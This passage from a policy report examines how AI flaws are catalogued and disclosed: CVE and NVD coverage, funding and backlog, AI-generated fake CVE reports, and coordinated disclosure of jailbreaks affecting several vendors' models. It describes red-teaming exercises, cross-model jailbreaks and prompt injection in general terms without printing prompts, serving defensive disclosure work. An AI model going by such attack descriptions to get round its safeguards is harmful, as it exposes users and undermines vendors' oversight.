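TrendAI's figure for 2024 is nearly four times the one that Fluency Security already considered inflated. All three companies sell security products or services, so they have a commercial interest in the subject. Much of the gap probably comes from differing definitions, with the large figures including ordinary bugs in software that runs or serves AI. Expel's *The AI CVE exploitation evidence story* starts from a list of products instead, and tracks over 1,250 CVE records across 50 types of vendor product. A count by product will include a weak password check in an AI tool, even though the same bug could occur in any software.

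Counting by weakness type avoids that problem but creates others. The 32 records that cite CWE-1427 include at least one apparent mistake, the IBM record. They also leave out some relevant flaws, because the entry's guidance suggests that jailbreaks and prompts built from outside sources that the product should not have trusted may belong under other types. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, used AI agents to sort records from 2021 to 2025 into three groups: flaws unrelated to AI, flaws in the AI supply chain, and attacks on the AI itself. This approach is more useful because it separates bugs that existing processes handle well from those that strain them. Without an official AI tag, each researcher has to decide again which records belong in each group.

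### What AVID, ATLAS and the AI Incident Database add

Three other public records cover some of what CVE leaves out. The sizes below are approximate and come from different years.

| Record | Who runs it | What it holds | Size | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) | AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, a non-profit | Failures of particular models and datasets, including bias and poor performance as well as security | A few dozen numbered vulnerabilities by the end of 2023, plus looser reports | Few security tools or patching rules refer to its identifiers |
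| MITRE ATLAS | MITRE | Methods of attacking AI, with defences and case studies | 15 case studies in 2022, more than 30 by late 2025 | Describes methods, so a user can't look up whether a product version is affected |
| AI Incident Database | Responsible AI Collaborative, a non-profit | Harms and near-harms involving AI, mostly from press reports | More than 1,000 incidents by 2025 | Often lacks the technical cause, and misses what never became public |

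The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) comes closest to a CVE list for AI. It can record that a model produces slurs or leaks training data without anyone first having to decide whether this is a security flaw. But vendors have no duty to respond to an AVID entry, and a company's security software is unlikely to raise an alert because of one.

ATLAS is most useful to people who plan defences or test systems. A bank's security team could use it to list the ways someone might poison a fraud detector, then check its own protections against each. In 2022, Musser and colleagues found that only one of the cases in ATLAS, the poisoning of Microsoft's chatbot Tay, resembled a real attack of a type that researchers study. They thought the collection probably missed a great many attacks because the affected organisations didn't want publicity.

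The AI Incident Database records harms, most of which don't require an attacker. Musser and colleagues found only four incidents that it labelled as deliberate in 2022. One was clearly data poisoning. The others were a stock market crash that may have involved manipulated trading algorithms, a blockchain incident that didn't involve AI, and a deepfake meant as a public warning. The database has grown a great deal since then, so these figures show only how little it held about attacks at the time. It is still more useful for learning which kinds of AI failure hurt people than for working out what to repair.

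None of the three can show users that a particular version of a product needs attention, as the best CVE records do. Users would have to combine the three by hand. A company worried about its AI office assistant might find the attack method in ATLAS, a similar failure in AVID and a resulting harm in the incident database, and still not know whether its own version was at risk.

### Extending CVE or building a separate register

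Most participants in the 2022 workshop wanted to extend CVE. They thought existing processes were probably broad enough for many AI flaws, as long as security staff got help from machine-learning specialists. The strongest argument for this is that the rest of the security world already depends on CVE identifiers. Scanners look for them, vendors cite them in advisories, and US agencies use them to guide patching. A new register wouldn't protect anyone until all these users connected to it. Palo Alto Networks argues that building on the existing system is the quickest way to get new AI standards adopted. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 likewise called for sharing AI vulnerabilities through existing mechanisms where possible.

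Many flaws also mix ordinary and AI weaknesses. The Kiro Web record lists both CWE-1427 (prompt injection) and an old type of command injection. If ordinary and AI flaws had separate databases, Amazon might have had to file the same flaw twice, or choose the database where fewer customers would see it.

The case for a separate register rests on flaws that don't belong to any single product. NVIDIA proposes asking whether an identifier would help users find and fix a problem in a particular model, or would only repeat that all models are open to a known class of attack. It thinks the identifier would nearly always do the second, and that such entries would add noise to a list meant for discrete, fixable weaknesses. NVIDIA has a stake in the question, because it makes models and AI software and would have to answer for some of the entries. It also doesn't ask for a separate register, and would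 leave most of these risks to access controls, monitoring and supply chain checks.

But a separate register could be better at recording attacks that work on several companies' models. If a jailbreak defeats five companies' models, a sixth company needs to know about it, but CVE would record it in five places or, more likely, not at all. A separate register could have one entry for the attack, listing the models that researchers tested, the dates, and how often it worked. It also would not have to give developers a right of first refusal. The main objection is that AVID already offers a separate place for such entries and has remained small. Without reporters, staff and users who depend on it, another register would probably remain small too. A public list of working jailbreaks would also help attackers, so its entries would have to describe the type of attack without printing the prompts.

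Senators Mark Warner and Thom Tillis introduced the Secure A.I. Act in May 2024. It would have required NIST to update the NVD for AI vulnerabilities, and CISA either to update the CVE programme or to develop a new process for voluntary reports. It would also have set up a separate public database of AI security and safety incidents. The bill lapsed when the session of Congress ended in January 2025.

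The two sides are largely arguing about different flaws. Extending CVE makes more sense for flaws that users of a named product may need to act on, including the library bug, most harmful prompt injections and a tampered public model, while a separate register makes more sense for jailbreaks and other attacks that work across products. A register would also meet the test of doing something companies don't do for themselves, because most of them exclude jailbreaks from their public programmes. Compromises are also possible. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, has become a numbering authority and is studying gaps in CVE coverage of AI agents, although SecurityBrief UK reported that its initial scope covers only its own tools.

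If governments choose to extend CVE, the easiest step is to press for clearer rules. CISA sponsors the programme and could push it to finish the playbook, publish the case studies and adopt an AI tag. Roots are also allowed to give extra guidance to the authorities under them, so a government body that acts as a Root could explain how to treat poisoned models without waiting for the Board to rewrite the rules. A public testing institute could apply to become a numbering authority for AI flaws that no one else covers, such as those in abandoned open models. It still couldn't record most jailbreaks unless the Board changed the rule on imperfect defences. Governments are also large customers, and could use their contracts to require AI suppliers to request identifiers for serious flaws in hosted services.

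A separate register would need support from a public body or a long-term grant, because its users would otherwise have little reason to build tools around it. Governments could fund AVID to do this instead of creating a new register. Either way, each entry should include the CVE identifier of any related product flaw, so that defenders who find one record can find the other. Governments could also ask developers to publish a stable version number for each hosted model and to announce when it changes. Without that, users cannot tell from a CVE record or a register entry whether the model that failed a test last month is the one they are using today.

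## Who pays for the shared databases, and can they keep up?

The US government pays for both the CVE programme and the NVD, through separate agencies. Since 2024, the CVE programme has come within a day of its contract expiring, and the NVD has fallen so far behind that NIST has stopped trying to analyse every record. The people who need to act on AI flaws that qualify for a CVE identifier depend on both databases to learn about them.

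### From identifier to security tool

When a numbering authority publishes a CVE record, the NVD copies it automatically within about an hour. Analysts at a NIST contractor then "enrich" the record with a severity score, a type of weakness, references and an applicability statement (a machine-readable list of affected products and versions). Security tools download the enriched record and compare it with what an organisation has installed. In the month before 7 April 2026, the NVD had about 300,000 visitors a day, according to the Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST’s Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026).

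If enrichment stops, a security team can still learn that the bug in the model-loading library exists, but it has to read the record to work out whether the company's version is affected. If the CVE programme stops, the NVD loses its main source of records, and vendors, researchers and tools have no common name for a new flaw.

### The contract that nearly lapsed

In April 2025 MITRE warned the CVE Board that its contract to run the programme was about to expire. In its letter, quoted in CRN's *CISA To Extend Funding For ‘Invaluable’ Vulnerability Program*, MITRE said it expected a lapse to damage national databases, security tools and incident response. CISA extended the contract the night before the deadline. The Record's *CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE* (2025) reported that the contract was worth $57.8 million and that the extension was for 11 months, to 16 March 2026.

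Accounts of the cause differ. Matt Hartman, CISA's acting head of cybersecurity, said there was no funding issue, only a contract administration problem. A MITRE vice president said CISA had "identified incremental funding" to keep the work going. The remedy depends on the cause. More money wouldn't prevent a missed renewal. That would take a better renewal process, which wouldn't help if an administration cut the budget. A second funder would give some protection against both problems.

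Even the people who govern the CVE programme have had trouble finding out what it costs. One Board member filed a freedom-of-information request about MITRE's work and payment, but the government refused it because it lacked detail, according to the CVE Board's minutes for September 2025.

The immediate danger passed in January 2026, when the Board heard that funding would not suddenly end in March and that plans extended well beyond that month. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a bulletin from the disclosure group disclose.io, described the money as a protected budget line. That makes an accidental lapse less likely, but the programme still has only one funder.

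### What went wrong at the NVD

The NVD's trouble also began with a contract. In January 2021 a larger company bought the firm that supplied NIST's analysts, which made the firm ineligible for a renewal reserved for small businesses. NIST managers knew this by July 2022 but had no replacement ready when the contract ended in February 2024, and enrichment virtually stopped. NIST signed a new contract in May but didn't have a fully trained team until November.

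At the same time, the NVD lost its funding from CISA, which had given it nearly $3.8 million in the 2023 fiscal year, about half its funding, and gave nothing the next year. The auditors criticised the division chief for being unwilling to request more money. NIST's lawyers replied that the division did ask, in a year when NIST's laboratory budget fell by about $20 million. They said it received one-off sums of about $2.3 million in 2024 and $2 million in 2025. Each sum replaced between half and two-thirds of what CISA had withdrawn.

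The auditors reviewed the period from October 2023 to December 2025. They interviewed staff and users, watched analysts at work and analysed the NVD's data. Three of their figures have since been misreported. One comes from a test in which the auditors drew 72 vulnerabilities at random and divided them among three of their own specialists, so that two people scored each one. The specialists managed to analyse 69 of them, and for 8 of those (12%) both people chose exactly the same ratings. *Policy Pulse* reported that NIST's severity scores matched those of independent assessors only 12% of the time, but the auditors never compared NIST's scores with anyone's.

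A basic CVSS score combines eight ratings, such as whether the attacker needs an account on the system. The test was strict because two people counted as disagreeing if they differed on any one rating, even if their final scores were close. The result is good evidence that scores depend on who assigns them, but weaker evidence about NIST's analysts, who train for several months and, according to NIST, double-check every score.

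The second figure, nearly 80%, is the share of CVE programme participants that supplied severity scores with their submissions in August 2025. The share of records that arrive with a score could be quite different, because some participants submit far more than others. The third figure, 60,000, is the auditors' projection of new vulnerabilities in 2026, but *Policy Pulse* mistook it for the size of the backlog. The backlog rose from about 13,000 at the start of June 2024 to over 27,000 at the end of 2025.

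Some of the delays affected urgent flaws, including ones in CISA's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers have already exploited. The auditors thought NIST should enrich each of these within one weekday of CISA adding it to the catalogue. NIST did not do so for 34% of the 226 they checked. But NIST had never set itself a deadline, so that figure depends on the auditors' choice of standard.

The auditors also surveyed people who had signed a 2024 open letter complaining about the NVD. Three-quarters of those who replied said they now relied on it less, but 80% still thought it offered data they couldn't get elsewhere. The second result is more informative because the survey went only to known critics.

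### How the backlog grows

A backlog grows by the gap between arrivals and capacity, multiplied by time:

*backlog at the end = backlog at the start + (monthly arrivals − monthly capacity) × number of months*

The NVD's backlog grew by about 14,000 vulnerabilities in the 19 months from June 2024 to December 2025. A fairly modest shortfall in processing, averaging roughly 740 a month, was enough to double the backlog.

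NIST publicly promised to clear the backlog by the end of September 2024. That would have required processing about 6,200 records a month, enough to cover new arrivals and a quarter of the backlog. The auditors estimated that even a fully staffed and trained team could have processed only about 5,300, and NIST has never processed more than 5,000 in a month.

NIST enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year. At that pace, 60,000 new records in 2026 would have added 18,000 to the backlog, bringing it to about 45,000. Another 45% increase would have been just enough to keep up with the new records.

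But the projection was far too low. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that new CVE records for the year passed 100,000 by 18 November. If NIST had kept trying to enrich every record at its 2025 pace, around 90,000 would have been waiting for enrichment by then. *CISA’s CVE program shake-up* (O'Flaherty, 2026) put the count at 67,000 in mid-September and forecast 96,000 for the full year. If the two counts were made the same way, the monthly rate of new records roughly doubled during the autumn.

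### What NIST has changed

On 15 April 2026, two weeks after receiving a draft of the audit, NIST stopped trying to enrich every record. It now prioritizes flaws with the greatest potential for widespread harm, including those in critical software and in CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities. It moved backlogged records from before March into a category called "Not Scheduled", and it no longer routinely scores records that already have a score. Users can email to ask for an exception.

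These changes shrank the official queue without anyone analysing the records in it. They are still a reasonable response to the numbers, but they leave users of less common products worse off. A flaw in a niche AI tool may now get an identifier and a score from its vendor, but no applicability statement unless somebody asks for one.

NIST accepted all six of the auditors' recommendations, including a strategic plan, a target date for clearing the backlog and coordination with CISA. Its lawyers still called the report unfair and incomplete, arguing that the auditors had ignored NIST's legal duties and the growing use of AI when the backlog began. AI explains the surge of 2026 better than it explains the start of the backlog, which followed the end of a contract. The lawyers also conceded that no single statute explicitly requires the NVD to exist. The auditors similarly noted that the law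 sets no specific requirements for how NIST should govern the database or what it should produce.

NIST had 60 days, until 25 July, to submit an action plan. Its public steps since then have mostly concerned automation. In August it asked for comments on the database's future, and the comment period closed on 13 October. ANSI's *Modernizing the National Vulnerability Database for the AI Era* (2026) lists the questions, including which tasks suit AI and whether today's identifiers, product names and severity scores are still adequate. NIST's *Shaping the NVD for the Future* also announced V-etalon, a tool that uses AI to help enrich records. In September the agency held a webinar on early results from an AI agent workflow at the NVD.

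### How AI-found flaws add to the load

Flaws in AI systems are still a small share of CVE records, and the recent surge in records comes largely from people using AI to find flaws in ordinary software. By late May, Anthropic's Project Glasswing alone had formally reported 530 serious bugs to maintainers, who had patched 75 of them.

Before a report reaches the NVD, a maintainer has to check that the flaw is real, and a numbering authority has to decide whether it needs an identifier and whether it already has one. At the CVE programme's July forum, some participants described at least a tenfold rise in reports, with many duplicates and false alarms. One speaker said that organisations find a flaw internally and then receive the same finding from outsiders months later. Careless reports used to be easy to spot, but many now look professional even when they are wrong. Daniel Larson of CISA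 said that AI tools also find flaws in abandoned projects, where it may be unclear who should assign the identifier.

AI also reduces some of this work. Participants used it to draft records, reproduce flaws and test whether an attacker could exploit them, but open-source maintainers tended to report little relief. The organisers treated their poll as a trial run, and people under strain had more reason to attend, so the CVE Program's summary is more reliable about the kinds of strain than about how large they are.

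Some false reports end up in the shared databases. The security company JFrog examined 55 CVE records from a single GitHub repository and found that AI had invented 54 of the flaws. The records still reached the NVD, and one had the maximum severity score of 10, according to *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws* (Constantin, 2026).

Jerry Gamblin of Empirical Security told the forum that talk of a catastrophe was misplaced. He said that CVE exists to name flaws, that a longer list partly reflects better reporting, and that only a small fraction of entries need urgent action. His colleague Ben Edwards saw signs that publication had grown recently but warned against relying on anecdotes. Gamblin is probably right about the danger to users. But his argument applies less to the people who handle reports, because they have to examine even the harmless ones to rule them out.

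### Turning AI labs into numbering authorities

One response is to make the companies whose models find the flaws do more of the checking. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* would let leading AI developers assign identifiers to flaws they discover in other organisations' products. A participating lab must:

- supply evidence that others can reproduce, and have a person validate the finding;
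- leave the identifier to the product's maker if the maker is itself a numbering authority, and check for duplicates;
- tell any other maker that it may choose a different authority, and wait 72 hours before assigning an identifier itself;
- notify the maker before going public, and offer a fix or mitigation where feasible, unless the maker has said it doesn't want one;
- assess whether the flaw matters in realistic conditions, and assign no identifier if it affects only unsupported or irrelevant set-ups.

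Labs must also classify the weakness and list the affected versions, which would spare NIST's analysts some work. The programme recommends that labs look first at critical software, unresponsive suppliers and products whose bug bounties have closed.

The pilot puts the cost of validation on the companies that create much of the load, which can afford it better than volunteer maintainers. But the work still depends on how quickly maintainers can respond. Seventy-two hours is short for someone who looks after a library at weekends, and a lab that is allowed to publish after that may be tempted to do so before a fix exists, despite its duty to minimise such exposure. A lab also makes the first decision on whether each of its discoveries qualifies, and it could gain publicity from a high count. The programme plans a formal review after six months, and it would be useful to track how many of the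 labs' records other people later disputed or withdrew, and how many of the flaws had a fix when the record appeared.

### Repair, automate or drop the scores

The auditors advised NIST to minimise its own severity scoring, and estimated that this would free about $800,000 over two years. That would help, but each year's saving is only about a tenth of what CISA used to contribute. NIST objected that suppliers may give biased scores to flaws in their own products, but it showed the auditors no evidence of this, and suppliers can draw on private information that NIST's analysts never see. NIST argued more convincingly that having one team follow one method makes scores easier to compare across suppliers.

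More training could make NIST's own scores more consistent, but neither training nor automation can supply missing facts about a flaw. When the Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General repeated its scoring test with an AI model, the results were about as inconsistent as the specialists' had been. Erick Galinkin of NVIDIA told the July forum that models can inflate severity when asked for a number, and may do better if they judge each rating separately against written criteria. Research presented by Obinna Okeke of Bowling Green State University found that models often recognise the right family of weakness but choose the wrong specific type. AI could therefore help by drafting enrichments for a person to check. Without that check, an automated system might score and classify JFrog's invented flaws as if they were real.

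NIST can't easily stop scoring, because US law requires it to assign severity metrics to vulnerabilities in open-source software. But the law doesn't require it to use CVSS or to calculate a new score for every flaw. NIST's current approach of adding missing scores and correcting clearly wrong ones looks about right.

Analysts could best spend the time this saves on applicability statements, which take up most of their time and which no other federal agency has produced since CISA stopped in December 2024. Even large vendors struggle to follow NIST's format, so analysts often redo the vendors' work, and outsiders have to email any additions to the official dictionary of product names. NIST is building a console that will let vendors enter the data themselves. This should help with ordinary software and AI libraries, but not with a hosted model that has no public version number.

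### One government or several

The scare of April 2025 produced several proposals for making the databases less dependent on Washington.

| Arrangement | Example | If a main funder withdraws | Risk of conflicting records |
|---|---|---|---|
| One government | CVE programme | New identifiers may stop | Low |
| Several governments' databases in parallel | NVD and the EU Vulnerability Database | The others continue, but still rely on CVE identifiers | Moderate, because scores and product data can differ |
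| A foundation or international body | CVE Foundation, GVC (both proposals) | Other funders may cover the gap | Low, if everyone accepts the new body |
| Decentralised numbering | GCVE | Other participants continue | High, because one flaw can get several numbers |

CISA argues that it should keep the lead because private bodies would face conflicts of interest. This is a serious objection to a programme financed by software companies, which might prefer to see fewer of their flaws listed, but a much weaker one if several governments finance it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *CVE at a Crossroads* proposes a successor catalogue of this kind, called the GVC, with money and operational support from other countries. In its September 2025 roadmap, CISA also considered more diverse funding, as Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Launches Roadmap for the CVE Program* reported, but insisted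 that the programme stay public and vendor-neutral.

The EU's database, run by its cybersecurity agency ENISA, builds on CVE identifiers, as the Institute for Security and Technology points out. It could therefore fill in for a failing NVD more easily than for a failing CVE programme. GCVE is more independent of the CVE programme because participating organisations can issue their own identifiers without waiting for a central body to allot them, though it remains compatible with existing CVE numbers. Luxembourg's computer incident response centre launched it during the April 2025 scare, according to The Stack's *CVE board member launches new CVE Foundation after MITRE crisis*.

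Conflicting identifiers do more damage than conflicting scores. If the library bug has two identifiers, one scanner may report it as two problems, and a team that fixes it under one identifier may leave it open under the other. If the bug has one identifier but two scores, users can see both scores and decide which source to trust.

Duplicate enrichment is also cheap. CISA started its own enrichment programme in May 2024, and the auditors counted at least 21,000 cases in which it and NIST did the same work, which cost NIST about $200,000, or less than $10 a case. CISA's programme gave defenders a second source of scores while NIST had no fully trained team, though the auditors called the money wasted. The larger failure was that NIST didn't use CISA's data to reduce its backlog until March 2025, because its system couldn't show which agency had supplied which data.

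The best arrangement would probably keep one shared set of identifiers, paid for by several governments, and let more than one public body enrich the records, with each entry labelled by source. Other governments would want a say in return for their money, and CISA has so far shown more interest in their advice than in sharing control. Until that changes, those governments could at least agree in advance with MITRE and the larger numbering authorities on who would issue identifiers if the US contract lapsed. GCVE could be the backup issuer, provided its participants agreed to map every identifier they issued back to CVE once the programme resumed.

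## Who should receive a report that an AI system is flawed, and who else should be told?

Before a flaw in an AI system can enter a public database, somebody has to report it to people who can act on it, and it is often unclear who those people are. A jailbreak found on one company's model may also work on its competitors' models, and Piao and colleagues found that more than a third of AI vendors have no established disclosure policy. Researchers have proposed two new arrangements for reporting AI flaws that borrow from coordinated disclosure, the routine for ordinary software in which the finder tells the vendor privately and the flaw becomes public after an agreed time.

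### What a neutral coordinator does

The finder and the vendor can handle most software flaws by themselves. They agree on an embargo, a period in which neither publishes the flaw, so that the vendor can prepare a fix. A coordinator can help when the vendor doesn't answer or when many vendors' products have the same flaw. CERT/CC's *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* also covers vendors known for threatening researchers. In such cases, a coordinator can act as a neutral third party or pass on the report without naming the reporter.

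CERT/CC checks a report and decides whether to take the case. It may decline a valid report because the flaw is minor or its staff are short of time. If it accepts, it contacts the vendor and plans a public "vulnerability note". CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* sets publication for 45 days after the initial report, whether or not a patch exists. CERT/CC may change the date, for instance if attackers are already using the flaw, and it will negotiate with vendors. It can't order a vendor to fix anything, so the publication date is probably its strongest means of persuasion.

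CERT/CC has handled AI cases for several years. In 2019 it published a note on a way to get malware past the machine-learning model in Cylance's antivirus software. The flaw never received a CVE identifier, according to *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024). A coordinator can therefore warn the public about flaws that the CVE list leaves out. In 2024, CERT/CC staff published a report on what they had learned from coordinating AI cases.

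CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) lists eight services vulnerable to one jailbreak, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and seven vulnerable to the other. Almost the same wording worked on all of them. CERT/CC notified five companies on 6 March, Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April, and published the note on 25 April. The first five had 50 days' notice and X had 17. The note lists Microsoft's Copilot as affected but does not list Microsoft among the companies notified.

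According to the note, various vendors sent statements and changed their services to block the jailbreaks. The note reproduces only DeepSeek's statement, in which the company called the finding a traditional jailbreak and not an architectural vulnerability. CERT/CC considered the jailbreaks low in severity on their own. The case is good evidence that an existing coordinator can warn several AI companies about one jailbreak, but the effect of the warnings is hard to judge because the note doesn't record which companies changed what.

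### Where AI strains the routine

A researcher who breaks one model often has no reason to try the others, according to Lauren McIlvenny, who directs threat analysis at CERT/CC's parent institute (*CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, Carnegie Mellon University). *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found little evidence that AI developers share the reports they receive with competitors whose models could plausibly have the same flaw.

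Even within one product, the company that made the model may be unable to fix the problem. At a hacking exercise in 2024, the organisers combined a language model with a separate safety filter. When the filter detected a harmful request, it prompted the model to refuse, although the organisers could have set it to block the reply. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) reports that this setting made jailbreaks easier. Testing either component alone could not have revealed the weakness. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model's version, how the reporter accessed it and where the reporter was, but most reporting systems collect only the model's name or leave the other details to an open text box.

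Models also make mistakes in normal use. Cattell and colleagues give the example of a spam filter. A vendor learns almost nothing from one missed email, and even thousands may only mean that the filter needs more training data, but a repeatable way past the filter is worth reporting. Reporters therefore need a fair sample of attempts, and vendors need to check that nobody has picked out only the failures.

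Some harmful failures don't involve an attacker. McGregor and colleagues cite two incidents in which lawyers submitted court briefs containing fake case law generated by language models. This harmed the lawyers, their clients and the courts, but a vendor's security team could reasonably say that there had been no security breach.

### Coordinated flaw disclosure

Cattell and colleagues propose reporting "flaws" instead of vulnerabilities, to cover statistical and non-security failures. They define a flaw as surprising behaviour that falls outside a model's stated intent and scope. The vendor publishes both in a model card, a document that describes the model. The intent is what the model is for and how well it should perform. The scope mainly lists known problems that the vendor doesn't expect to fix within a year.

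One sample card is for a malware detector that misses one malicious file in ten on each large customer's data. A report that it missed a single file would fail, but a report that it missed three in ten across a fair sample would succeed.

The reporter submits sample inputs, the outputs that the model should not have given, and an argument that these outputs contradict the card. Software reruns the samples to confirm the behaviour. The vendor then decides whether the data supports the claim and whether the behaviour violates the card. A reporter who disagrees with a rejection can appeal to an independent panel, which can examine the vendor's confidential data without necessarily showing it to the reporter. If the report succeeds, the system keeps the samples and reruns them periodically, because the flaw may return in a later version of the model.

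The main weakness is that vendors write the cards, so a company that promises little has few promises to break. Cattell and colleagues acknowledge that the card for one of Mistral's base models was too sparse for the process to work. Their partial remedy is a "common use" clause, which would bring a use into scope once enough people had adopted it, whatever the vendor intended, but they don't say how many people would be enough. They suggest that expert audit panels already under discussion could hear appeals, but don't say who would pay for this. The process also sends each report to only one vendor and has no step for warning others.

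### The trial at DEF CON

Shortly before the framework's first trial, Axios' *The search for a new way to report AI model flaws* (2024) noted that the reports AI companies receive are often about problems that don't scale, such as a hard-to-guess set of questions that tricks a model. The trial took place that August at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas. Over two days, 495 participants looked for flaws in OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. OLMo's documentation deliberately made claims that the model could not meet. Participants submitted 200 reports and won $7,400 of the $10,000 available.

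Reviewers sent most submissions back at the first stage, most often because the participant had demonstrated one instance of a known type of failure rather than a systematic flaw. In response, the reviewers offered $50 for an interesting single prompt and $500 for a systematic failure. They received so many single-prompt jailbreaks that they stopped paying for them after the first day. One security engineer who had relied on such jailbreaks went on to demonstrate systematic failures, and earned $2,350 in total.

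Another participant showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it wrong. The reviewers changed the model card to say that the model was not meant to give legal advice. The change warns users who read the card, but it doesn't affect the model's behavior.

The trial suggests that some security researchers can learn to write statistical reports within two days with a lot of help. McGregor and colleagues thought the event would have failed without staff to work through problems with participants in real time. They compared judging each report to a small peer review, and some reports needed a lawyer or another specialist to judge them.

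The trial is weaker evidence that the process would be fair. The reviewers came from the Allen Institute and a partner organisation. Volunteers helped participants argue their case, but nobody tested a truly independent appeal. The people who assessed the trial had also helped run it. Because only one developer took part, the trial did not show how companies should share information about a flaw.

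### A standard report and a coordination centre

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Shayne Longpre, Kevin Klyman and others, deals more directly with flaws that affect several companies. It grew out of a 2024 workshop on outside testing of AI. Workshop participants called for standard flaw reports, disclosure programmes for AI and better infrastructure for sharing information about flaws, according to Carnegie Mellon University.

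Under the proposal, researchers would use a common report template and follow rules of engagement, which set out what testers may do. Developers would define a clear scope for testing and offer a safe harbour to testers who followed the rules. Bugcrowd, which runs bug bounties and so would gain from more of them, welcomed the plan.

A disclosure coordination centre would send each report to the organisations it concerned. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes how these organisations could subscribe to tags. For example, Meta might subscribe to "Llama 3.3", the name of one of its models, and a government agency might subscribe to "Impacts: Cybersecurity".

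Longpre and several colleagues have since built part of this system as FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting website. They first consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations and compared 12 existing reporting systems, whose forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Only three of the systems allowed anonymous reports.

The form on the FLARE-AI site has up to 30 fields, six of them required. Users first state whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it deliberately, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, the site directs them to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence can be a crime. Other users can choose recipients from dozens of developers, agencies and databases, and the site sends the same machine-readable report to each one they choose.

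CERT/CC is one possible recipient. Its experts and a specialist AI team at its parent institute review the reports and, if they think it is warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. A basic form of the proposed centre therefore exists, but there is no evidence yet that it speeds up fixes. Longpre and colleagues tried early versions with security researchers and corrected points that confused them. They left the effects on reporting rates and handling times for later research.

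### One jailbreak, four models

Suppose a researcher finds a jailbreak that works on model A in 16 of 20 attempts. The researcher doesn't know that it also works on models B, C and D, which belong to other companies. The table shows how a centre might handle the report if it combined FLARE-AI's form with CERT/CC's 45-day policy. The other dates are invented.

| Day | Who is told | What they receive |
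|---|---|---|
| 0 | A's developer and the centre | The prompts, the version of A, how the researcher reached it, and the success rate |
| 5 | The developers of B, C and D | The same report, plus the centre's test results for their own models |
| 38 | Large companies with products built on the four models | Advice on reducing the risk, without the prompts |
| 45 | The public | The type of attack, the versions tested, success rates, developers' replies and mitigations, without the prompts |
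| Later | The developers, and the public if the flaw returns | Results from rerunning the prompts on new versions |

Tags alone wouldn't get the report to the developers of B, C and D, who have no reason to subscribe to a competitor's model. Somebody at the centre has to try the prompts on other models, which takes staff and permission to test. The centre could skip this step by sending the report to every developer on day 0, but that would give a working jailbreak to companies that might not need it. In CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), agencies from four countries warn that embargoes with many participants are more likely to leak.

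Once the centre knows which models are affected, it should tell all their developers on the same day. In the 2025 case, CERT/CC notified the last company 33 days after the first. If D's developer never replies, the centre can still publish on day 45 and say that the developer did not reply. It might wait longer if the jailbreak gave real help with building a weapon, since CERT/CC's policy allows a different date for especially serious threats.

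### Secrecy when no patch exists

An embargo on disclosing a flaw in ordinary software can end when the vendor releases a patch. Participants in the 2022 workshop didn't settle what to do about AI flaws that may never be patched. Keeping such a flaw secret might protect users from attack, but it might also stop them from protecting themselves.

The argument for secrecy is that attackers can also use a public warning to find the flaw. If no patch is coming, the information stays useful to them for as long as people use the model. The risk is greater with jailbreaks and prompt injections because an attacker may only have to copy some text.

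But attackers may discover the flaw themselves, which is why the agencies behind the 2026 guidance say that long embargoes don't necessarily reduce risk. Users who don't know about a flaw can't restrict what an assistant may do or switch to another product, and companies that build on a model need the same information. Existing practice favours eventual disclosure. CERT/CC has a 45-day rule, and Cattell and colleagues cite researchers who got ChatGPT to reveal training data, told OpenAI privately and published after 90 days.

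Lohn and Hoffman advised disclosing mitigations so that users without a patch could still reduce their risk. They also wanted disclosures to include working exploits more often, because many attacks on machine learning ignored practical obstacles such as changes in lighting. That makes sense for an attack on a camera that may work only in a laboratory. But a researcher who has used a jailbreak on a public chatbot has already shown that it works, and publishing the exact wording would probably help attackers more than users.

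Who else should be told about a flaw depends largely on whether the people at risk can act on the warning. If an email assistant is open to prompt injection, a company that uses it can stop it from sending messages, so the company should be told soon. But the potential victims of a weapon built with a jailbroken model can't protect themselves by reading a vulnerability note, so the argument for keeping the details secret is much stronger, although other developers with the same flaw still need them. A coordinator can often publish the mitigations and withhold the prompts, but this compromise is imperfect because a skilled attacker may be able to reconstruct the attack from a general description.

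### Whether the July 2026 guidance covers AI

CISA and the US National Security Agency published their guidance on 15 July 2026 with cybersecurity bodies from the UK, the Netherlands and Japan. The guidance is for software manufacturers and online service providers, and it never mentions AI. It presumably applies to companies that sell access to a chatbot, since they are online service providers.

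The advice from CISA and its partners works well for bugs in the software around a model. They tell suppliers to publish a disclosure policy, accept reports from the public and acknowledge each one within a set time, such as two to three business days. They also advise against blanket restrictions such as non-disclosure agreements, which OpenAI and Anthropic require in their private jailbreak programmes.

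The guidance is less suitable for flaws in models. It describes a vulnerability as an exploitable weakness in software, hardware or configuration, and doesn't make clear whether a jailbreak counts. Under the guidance, researchers should exploit a flaw only as much as they need to confirm it, and suppliers may prohibit "repeatedly accessing the system". The agencies were probably thinking of break-ins, but someone testing a jailbreak has to repeat it many times to measure how often it works.

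The guidance also sets no standard deadline for fixing or publishing a flaw. A short supplement on AI could permit repeated queries, request success rates in reports, and advise suppliers to contact a coordinator when a flaw may affect other companies' models.

### What a government could supply

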